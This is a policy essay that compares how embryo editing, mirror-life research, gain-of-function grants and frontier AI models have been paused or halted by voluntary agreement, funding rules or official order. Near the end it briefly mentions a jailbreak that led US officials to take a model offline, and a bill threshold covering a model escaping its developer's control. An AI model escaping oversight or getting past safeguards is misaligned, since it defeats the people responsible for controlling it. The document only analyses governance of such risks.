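Most of the conditions that had supported the earlier pauses were missing. The editing tool, CRISPR, was cheap, hundreds of laboratories could use it, and any good fertility clinic had the other skills needed. He Jiankui did not depend on a cautious funder. No major journal published the work, but journals can refuse a paper only after the experiment is over. The norm had also become less clear. In 2017 a report from the US National Academies concluded that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited it to support his project.

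Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan or the pregnancy before the public did. Some told him that they disapproved, but none raised a public alarm, and there was no obvious authority for them to call. As at OpenAI in May 2026, people had seen the warning signs, but the information did not reach anyone who would act on it.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice on 30 December 2019, 400 days after the news broke. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium, suggesting an initial term of five years. Berg's group had asked fellow scientists to hold back in 1974, but the 2019 signatories wanted national governments to commit to the pause.

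### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, but scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026).

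In 2019 about 30 biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria as one of them. The foundation awarded two grants for the work that year, together worth nearly $4 million according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Chemists had warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by ordinary life, but nobody had followed this up. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the 2019 meeting, told Ornes that there were no immunologists or infectious disease specialists at the meeting.

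Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who had been studying biosecurity risks, described the danger of mirror cells to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in February 2022. Relman asked specialists to find a mistake in the argument, and none could. A larger group, including researchers who had hoped to build mirror cells, then tried to refute it. The group published its warning in *Science* in December 2024, 34 months after Esvelt and Relman spoke.

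Adamala, Agashe and colleagues explain the danger of mirror bacteria in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. Immune cells might not detect a mirror bacterium, because their receptors fit molecules of a particular shape. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It would not necessarily starve, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. It could therefore infect many species and persist in the environment between infections. Scientists could make it depend on a chemical found only in laboratories, but it might evolve to live without the chemical, or somebody could remove the safeguard.

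Adamala and colleagues recommend barring research that aims to create mirror bacteria and ask funders not to pay for it. They would also bar making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, and they suggest monitoring sales of the components of mirror DNA. They want no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Most research on building ordinary cells from scratch would also continue.

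This advice was not binding, and it has been enforced mainly by funders. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, for example, announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. At a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, the experts agreed that nobody should create mirror life, and a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found no formal moratorium 14 months after the warning. The US then went further in July 2026 by banning federal funding for dangerous research, including research on mirror organisms.

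Nobody can be sure that everyone has stopped. Researchers writing in Think Global Health, an online magazine, know of no scientist who still aims to create mirror life. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, note that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, and expect that some scientists may pursue it despite the warnings. The Think Global Health writers may well be right about the present, but their evidence is that they have not heard of anyone. In early November 2018, most embryo researchers had not heard of anyone creating gene-edited babies either, and the birth of the first ones became public later that month.

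Unlike the bird flu pause, this one has no end date. Adamala and colleagues would reconsider it if compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. This condition is more sensible than a fixed number of days, but they do not name a body to judge the evidence.

### Where to stop

Scientists disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be and which earlier steps to restrict. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, considers the evidence for immune evasion weak. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones, and called the alarm premature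 in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

Early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was initially unworried because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after realising that the process could fail much earlier, before the body had detected an infection.

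Researchers can test some of this safely, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules or putting ordinary bacteria in a mirror-image environment. These experiments deserve priority, because most of the argument on both sides is still theoretical.

The hardest dispute is over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that assemble proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins in bulk. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota would stop there because, in her view, the remaining steps to a living organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China sees a large gap between a ribosome and a living cell and wants the mirror ribosome for making medicines (*Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, *Nature*, Zhu, 2025). Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology*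 (2026) were also divided. One thought it was too early to decide how to reduce the risk. Ellington doubted the danger but suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

The earlier rule weighs the loss from stopping harmless work (*C*) against the loss from allowing dangerous work (*L*), and it gives a stronger case for stopping work on mirror bacteria than on mirror ribosomes. For a mirror bacterium, *C* is small because chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways, while *L* could include much of life on Earth, so even someone who thinks the danger very unlikely should accept a ban. For a mirror ribosome, *C* is larger and the danger less direct, so Zhu's objections are much stronger.

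Waiting for a clearer sign is risky, though. Kalra and colleagues argue that adjusting the rules as evidence comes in would offer little protection, because there may be few reliable warnings before the first mirror organism exists. Related research is also moving quickly. Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported in the *New York Times* in July that Adamala's team had made simple synthetic cells that feed, grow and reproduce. The 2024 warning supported most work of this kind, so Adamala has not broken any promise. But the work brings researchers closer to a method for assembling cells, which anyone trying to build a mirror cell would need in addition to mirror-image molecules.

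### Why this is harder in AI

AI researchers have consciously copied the biologists. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met. Attendees agreed on 23 principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The leaders of OpenAI and DeepMind signed them.

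On 22 March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the developers would not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including prominent AI researchers.

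No leading company paused in response to the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not then training GPT-5, but he was describing its schedule. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, earlier in March. The leading companies also carried on after October 2025, when the institute organised a broader statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

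The frontier AI companies are few enough to meet in one room, which should make a pause easier than in embryo editing. But the incentives are much less favorable to a pause.

| Work | Groups able to do it | Gain from a secret breach | Who could make a breach costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few | Little until publication | Funders, journals and colleagues |
| H5N1, 2012 | A few dozen | Little until publication | Funders, journals and colleagues |
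| Embryo editing, 2018 | Hundreds | Fame, once announced | Courts, but only afterwards |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | None yet | Little practical use | Funders |
| Frontier AI, 2023 | A handful | A better product than competitors have | Hardly anyone outside the company |

A biologist who secretly breaks a pause gains little until publishing the results, which reveals the breach. An AI company can secretly train a model, use it internally and profit from it without publishing a paper. Its investors, unlike a public funder of biology, stand to lose money if it waits. Time horizons currently double about every 110 days, so a company that stopped alone for six months could fall behind its competitors by a factor of about three. With five companies, a pause would have a 95% chance of holding if each were 99% likely to comply, but only a 3% chance if each were 50% likely.

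The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic share some of the concern. In May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not call for anyone to stop anything. A company might agree to stop if its competitors did, but it would need a way to check on them. The March letter called for checks of this kind but did not provide a way to make them. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also have to worry about competition law, which Berg's group did not.

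Researchers are more likely to agree to a narrower pause. Scientists could give up mirror bacteria relatively easily because they could still have nearly all the useful molecules. In general-purpose AI, the capable model that worries people is usually also the product the developer most wants to sell, so a pause would keep it off the market. Developers have been more willing to stop dangerous activities that have little commercial value. For example, Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations on the day it began looking for break-ins in July 2026, without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

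## Stopping biological research by official order

Unlike a voluntary pause, an official order can bind a researcher who disagrees with it, provided the authority controls something the researcher needs. In the US, the FDA controls permission to test drugs on people, and agencies such as NIH control much of the money for laboratory research. Both can stop work within days. The main difference is that the FDA then has a fixed deadline for responding to the people it has stopped.

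### The clinical hold

A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays or suspends a trial in people. Before testing an unapproved drug, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) must send the agency a description of the drug, its animal tests and the trial plan. The trial can begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects.

The FDA can put an early trial on hold if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the safety information given to them is misleading or seriously incomplete. It can also do so if the sponsor has supplied too little information to judge the risk. This last ground saves a lot of time because the agency doesn't have to prove that a drug is dangerous before stopping its use. The FDA can put a later trial on hold for any of these reasons, or if the trial's design clearly cannot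 meet its aims.

The FDA can order a clinical hold by phone. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, it is supposed to try to settle the matter with the sponsor first. Once the hold begins, nobody new may enter the trial, and existing participants stop taking the drug unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. The agency must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The sponsor can reply at any time, and the FDA must respond within 30 days of receiving a complete reply. A sponsor that still disagrees can appeal to more senior officials.

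The deadline requires the FDA to answer, but not to let the trial restart. If a sponsor takes 60 days to collect the missing data, the FDA must respond by day 90, but it may ask for more data. The trial stays stopped in the meantime, even if the FDA misses its deadline.

In 2025 the FDA used this power against Sarepta Therapeutics, an American company that makes gene therapies for muscular dystrophy. Two boys who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys, its approved treatment for the Duchenne form of the disease. Sarepta announced the first death on 18 March and the second on 15 June. A man in a trial of a related therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, also died of liver failure. On 18 July the FDA announced a hold on Sarepta's limb-girdle trials.

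The FDA could not use a clinical hold to stop sales of Elevidys, because a hold applies only to trials. Suspending its licence would have been a much more drastic step, so the agency asked Sarepta to stop all shipments voluntarily. The company refused, arguing that it had seen no new safety problem in patients who could still walk. It gave in on 21 July and stopped shipments at the end of the following day. On 28 July the FDA said that shipments for patients who could walk could resume.

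The hold was quick, but it came 122 days after Sarepta announced the first death. Some of that time was reasonable, because one death in a very sick group of patients is hard to interpret and the first two deaths involved a different product. But both products used the same type of virus to carry genes into the body, so the earlier deaths were relevant to the trials. The power to stop work quickly does little to shorten the time officials take to decide whether to use it.

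### Control through funding

The FDA has authority over a trial regardless of who pays for it, but only when someone plans to treat people. A virologist who alters influenza in a laboratory may have no such plan. US law requires registration and inspection for the most dangerous listed pathogens. For research on other pathogens, the government has relied mainly on conditions attached to its funding.

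In 2012, during the dispute over H5N1 bird flu, the US government began checking the research it funded on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of risky experiment. In September 2014, it required universities to make the same checks. According to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*, officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on these agents and found that only a handful needed special attention.

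Laboratory accidents in the summer of 2014 increased the pressure for stronger measures. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health. On 17 October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air between mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop them voluntarily.

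The pause affected 21 NIH projects, but the agency later exempted 10 of them, including work on MERS that scientists needed for testing treatments. The original definition had therefore included many projects that officials did not want to stop, and the exemptions let them correct this without waiting for a new policy.

The pause lasted 1,159 days. Advisers took until May 2016 to assess the risks and benefits and recommend a system of review, and the government took about as long to turn their advice into rules. It lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for reviewing grants. Under this framework, a panel from across the department examined proposals that could create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", which roughly meant a deadly and highly contagious agent that researchers had made deadlier or more contagious.

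The panel saw only the proposals that a funding agency chose to refer. By 2021 it had reviewed three projects, and the department did not publish the names of the panel's members. Very few projects may have met the definition, but outsiders had little reason to trust the low number, because the agency that decided whether to refer a project was also the one that wanted to fund it.

The next policy came out on 6 May 2024 and covered far more research. ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024) describes a change from a short list of pathogens to broad categories, including agents that threaten crops and livestock. But the policy was narrower than one proposed the previous year, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The government gave institutions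 a year to prepare, so the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

### Two days to stop, 441 to replace

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. Gain-of-function experiments give a biological agent new or stronger properties, and the order targeted the minority that could make an agent more dangerous. It directed officials to suspend federal funding for that research and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

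NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) of 7 May also cancelled the agency's plans to carry out the 2024 policy. Carrying out the rest of the order took much longer.

| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | Trump signs the order | 0 |
| 7 May 2025 | NIH refuses new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research | 2 |
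| 18 June 2025 | NIH announces terminations and suspensions, effective immediately | 44 |
| 30 June 2025 | Deadline for grant holders to check their own projects | 56 |
| 2 September 2025 | Replacement policy due | 120 |
| 20 July 2026 | Date of the replacement policy | 441 |
| 28 July 2026 | NIH announces the policy | 449 |
| 18 October 2026 | Independent review board due | 531 |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies' guidance due | 561 |
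| 16 January 2027 | Institutions' own review groups due | 621 |

The replacement was 321 days late. Stopping a category of work is easier than defining it well, and a government that fears a pandemic may sensibly stop the work first. But once the work has stopped, officials lose much of their reason to hurry. Each further week of delay harms the suspended researchers, who could not force a decision.

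NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) of 18 June stated that NIH would accept no requests for exceptions for research that met the order's definition, and would suspend that research "at least until" the new policy was in place. A clinical hold can also last a long time, but the sponsor can end it by satisfying the FDA, whereas the end of this suspension depended on when officials finished writing a policy.

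The new policy did not end the suspensions either. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said they would continue until agencies had issued guidance and the review board existed. The deadline for the guidance is uncertain because the policy gives agencies 120 days in one place and 180 in another. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that implementation was planned for mid-November, which fits the 120-day deadline.

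The deadlines for the board and the 120-day guidance have passed, but it is unclear whether the government met either. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page listed no new guidance and still described the flagged research as paused. If the guidance arrived on 17 November and the board took its full 90 days to review a project, its decision would come in mid-February 2027, about 20 months after NIH announced the suspensions.

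### The projects that stopped

In July 2025, Treatment Action Group (2025), an American organisation that campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 projects that NIH had suspended that summer, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. In a letter, NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Tuberculosis is an odd disease to put first on this list. It spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it with antibiotics, so an altered strain would be unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. It also kills more than a million people a year, so delaying research on it would do serious harm.

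NIH had flagged 12 of the tuberculosis projects for possibly making the bacterium resistant to treatment or harder to detect. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist drugs, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it. The group has an interest in getting the money restored, but its description shows how the order could stop ordinary research. One way to learn how a microbe becomes resistant is to grow it with a drug and examine the survivors, which are more resistant than their ancestors.

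Other suspensions are harder still to understand. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, describes suspended projects that studied antibodies against deadly viruses without working directly with any pathogen.

NIH and its critics broadly agree about how the list was compiled. NIH's leaders asked staff at its infectious disease institute for every project that might fall under the definition. The staff listed the projects, then removed some they judged not dangerous. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH says the staff made this assessment "inappropriately" and that Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered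 safe.

Memoli's decision is defensible as a first step. The staff worked for the institute that funded the projects, and under the 2017 framework, funders that assessed their own projects in this way had sent almost none for review. Briefly pausing all suspicious projects and then having them checked independently would have been a good way to deal with that conflict of interest.

But NIH discarded the second check it had, and no independent check followed. In the earlier example of 59 flagged projects, a short hold and a second check blocked less than a tenth as much harmless work as stopping all of them for a year. Forty projects suspended for about 14 months, from July 2025 to early September 2026, come to roughly 47 project-years. Nobody outside the government can say how much of that work was dangerous, because no official body has announced a final judgement on it.

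ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, told NIH in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions hampered work on treatments and diagnostics. The letter had no formal effect because the order did not require NIH to reply.

### What the July 2026 policy requires

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research on any biological agent. Research falls into this category if it meets two conditions. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

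- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
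- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals, or serious losses in farming and trade.

The 2012 policy listed almost the same seven outcomes, but it applied them only to its 15 listed agents and used them to decide which projects needed extra care. The new policy drops the list of agents and makes the outcomes grounds for refusing funding. Work on a virus is no longer exempt because the virus is unlisted, but researchers working on thousands of harmless microbes now have to ask whether the rule covers them.

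Everyone applying for federal life science money must declare in writing whether their proposal is or might be dangerous gain-of-function research, and their institution must certify the declaration. If the proposal might qualify, the researcher and a review group of at least five people at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, the researcher and review group must also write a plan to change the experiments to avoid prohibited research.

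The proposal then goes to the independent review board, a single body for the whole government. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement, and their names will be public. The board should give its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and the funding agency makes the final decision. If a declared emergency or national security makes the work urgent, an agency head who believes the benefits exceed the risks can request a 30-day review.

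If research may meet the definition at any point during the work, the lead researcher must stop it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This deadline is much shorter than those in the state AI laws, and it runs from a suspicion rather than a confirmed result. In principle, the rule reduces both the reporting and the action stages of the response chain to a day.

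After that, the researcher may wait a long time. The policy sets no deadline for the agency to respond to the notice, and it provides no appeal.

| | Clinical hold | July 2026 policy, work under way |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops the work | The FDA | The lead researcher |
| Grounds | A list in the regulations, including too little information | The research may meet the definition |
| Speed | As fast as a phone call | Immediately, with notice within 24 hours |
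| Written reasons from the authority | Within 30 days | Not required |
| Deadline for an answer | 30 days after a complete reply | None |
| Reach | Trials of unapproved drugs, whoever pays | Federally funded research |

The penalties also make mistakes risky. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for new life science funding for up to five years. This can happen for failing to "recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody planned, and the policy doesn't protect people who report it promptly. Cautious researchers might therefore report everything odd, while cynical ones might avoid tests that would reveal a problem.

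Audits are meant to catch people who declare risky work safe. The board may check up to 25% of negative declarations a year, chosen at random, but it would still comply if it checked none. Suppose agencies receive 10,000 negative declarations a year and 20 are wrong. Auditing a quarter would mean checking 2,500 files, or about ten every working day, and would find about five of the mistakes if the auditors recognised every one they saw. A board that also has to review proposals within 90 days is unlikely to manage ten careful audits a day. It would do better to check more of the declarations about dangerous viruses and fewer of those about yeast, while keeping a small random sample of the rest.

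### The dispute over the definition

*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) presents the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argues that such work can endanger American lives and that independent assessment and strong enforcement will make oversight more accountable. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work.

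The 2017 framework had a conflict of interest because it relied on funders to refer their own projects, and they referred very few. A single board with named members and a public yearly report is an improvement, even though the agencies set it up and can reject its advice.

The claim that the new rules leave less to interpretation is much weaker. The White House promised in *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) that the order would discourage the "subjective interpretation" that researchers had used to evade oversight. Within about two months, NIH's staff and its principal deputy director had read the same order, looked at the same grants, and disagreed about which projects belonged on the list.

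Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long argued for stricter control of this research, and he cautiously welcomed the 2025 order. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying that the effect of the 2026 policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism is the most damaging because he supports regulation.

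The policy's text supports him. Almost any study of drug resistance could produce one of the seven outcomes, so a board's decision depends almost entirely on the second condition, the possible harm to society. A strict board could find a conceivable way for most work on infectious disease to lead to a crisis. A footnote says that a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments should be weighed against the harm, and a lenient board could use it to approve experiments that the policy was written to stop. The policy excludes outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely, which helps a little, but it doesn't define "substantial risk".

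Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, is harsher: she thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. That effect would be worrying even if it were not intended. She also points out that scientists often do experiments because they cannot predict the results. A written declaration made before the work begins can therefore only be a guess. The 24-hour rule is a sensible way to deal with wrong guesses, but it would work better if researchers did not also risk punishment for failing to recognise an unexpected result.

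ASM objects that the policy's broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Better laboratories would reduce accidents, which is probably enough for most pathogens, but they would do much less to prevent somebody from using published results to build a weapon. Even a very good laboratory could still leak a pathogen from one of the few experiments that could start a pandemic.

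The tuberculosis projects will be an early test of how the board interprets the definition. If it clears most of them quickly, the second condition is working as intended. If it rejects them, researchers will reasonably conclude that the government has banned a large part of ordinary microbiology. The board could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a dozen worked examples, with its reasons, before it rules on anything. Its yearly reports need only cover its recommendations, and the first may arrive long after researchers have decided which projects to avoid.

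### Work beyond the policy's reach

The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the US considers a concern. A federally funded scientist can therefore write and use software that designs new biological agents. The policy applies if the scientist proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory.

There is a good case for not extending stop orders to design work done on a computer. A design alone cannot infect anyone, and many of the same methods help researchers develop vaccines and drugs. A ban would also be very hard to enforce, since the work needs no containment laboratory. But a design can be copied and sent abroad in seconds, and the person who made it may have no federal grant. A company that sells DNA may then have the last chance to intervene, and in most cases it has no legal duty to screen the order. For now, the White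 House science office is to convene a group to monitor research that combines AI and biology, but the policy gives the group no power to stop that research.

The policy leaves a larger gap for privately funded work. A university that takes federal life science funding must check all of its life science research against the definition, whoever pays for it. Once a year, it must report any privately funded work that meets the definition to its main federal funder. The policy strongly encourages the university to stop that work but does not require it to. If two laboratories in the same building ran the same experiment, and it met the definition, the one with a federal grant would have to halt and report it within 24 hours, while the one funded by a foundation could continue even after the annual report.

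A company with no federal funding does not have to report. The government encourages it to adopt similar oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its chances of getting federal money later, but this warning does not matter to a company that never intends to apply.

The 2024 policy had the same weakness. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) noted that it gave the government no direct control over privately funded research, at a time when cryptocurrency investors were putting money into pandemic prevention. The government can still exert some indirect pressure because so many institutions depend on NIH funding, but that pressure is weakest on a rich backer who can pay for a separate laboratory.

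Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research* explains that the 2025 order told officials to develop and carry out a strategy to govern, limit and track dangerous gain-of-function research that had no federal funding. They had 180 days, until the start of November 2025. According to a footnote in the new policy, which came more than eight months after that deadline, a working group "will" explore the options, and stopping all of this research in the US would take an act of Congress.

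## Who can halt an AI project, and on what evidence

The US government stopped risky pathogen research by refusing grants, but it cannot stop frontier AI that way. It needs another way to control developers, and the right one depends on whether it wants to stop training, internal use or release. A training run is a long computing job that outsiders may not know about. Once the model exists, the company's staff can use it, for instance to write code or run experiments. The company may then release it, and customers come to depend on it. Evidence of danger builds up over these stages, but stopping also becomes more disruptive and less complete.

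### What officials can stop today

| | United States | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | No dedicated law | Little direct power | No dedicated law | Outside the rules on public AI services |
| Internal use | No dedicated law | Little direct power | No dedicated law | Outside the rules on public AI services |
| Public release | Voluntary 30-day review | The Commission can restrict it, normally after hearing the developer | Data protection regulator, on privacy grounds | Many services need a security assessment and registration first |
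| Model already in use | Officials took one offline overnight in June 2026 | The Commission can withdraw or recall it | Data protection regulator, within 24 hours if urgent | Regulators can suspend the service; no fixed timetable |

On 12 June 2026 the US government took a released Anthropic model offline, although Congress has passed no law on when officials may halt a frontier model. According to the Miami Herald, this happened overnight because of one disputed jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards), before any court had considered the matter. Officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to patch every jailbreak before release, which may be impossible. This is about as fast as oversight can be, but a company cannot plan around a demand it may be unable to meet.

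Otherwise, the federal government relies mostly on cooperation. An executive order in early June set up the voluntary review, according to Digital Applied (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes President Trump's later agreement with AI companies as "morally binding", which leaves the companies largely to police themselves. According to AEI, the state laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports rather than on stopping models.

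Britain has no AI act, and its AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data, but a model that helps people make weapons may not break any privacy rules.

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. The rules exempt models that the public in mainland China cannot use, so they do not cover training or internal use. Officials could probably stop either informally, since Chinese companies have strong reasons to do what the government asks.

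Most other governments can do little more than observe. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied places with no frontier developer, counting the EU as one jurisdiction. Almost every evaluation body they found lacked the power to act on its results, and only the EU made evaluation mandatory for developers.

### The European Commission's powers

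The Commission has the strongest written powers over general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93), and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

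The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model (stop supplying it) or recall it (take it out of service where customers already use it). The Commission does not have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, but it can skip this step in urgent cases.

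So far the Commission has mainly used the mildest of these powers, which is requesting information. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August, 22 days after the powers took effect (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026) dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies (*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about systemic risk.

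On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. There is no sign that the Commission has ordered a recall.

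Too few staff and late notice of incidents could slow the AI Office down. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, or roughly one for each company that received a request. Only some of those companies make the most dangerous models, but a serious evaluation takes several people weeks. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a corporate blog post.

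The Commission also has much less power before a model reaches the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and that developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before release, and the power to restrict, withdraw or recall covers supplying a model, not training it.

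### Whether the government must argue first

In the US, the main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with other sponsors. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Anthropic was also circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Both bills set almost the same harm threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The important difference is whether the government must win its argument before or after a model stops.

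To suspend a model under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, DC, and persuade a judge that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

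The best argument for the draft is that a judge is harder to pressure than a minister. An official who can switch off a model overnight could do so to punish a company or help its competitor. Anthropic had good reason to worry about this after June. The company also accepts that some power to stop models is necessary, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

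Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes the main objection, which is that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. This is convincing, because officials needed no judge in June and the draft would require one every time. The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

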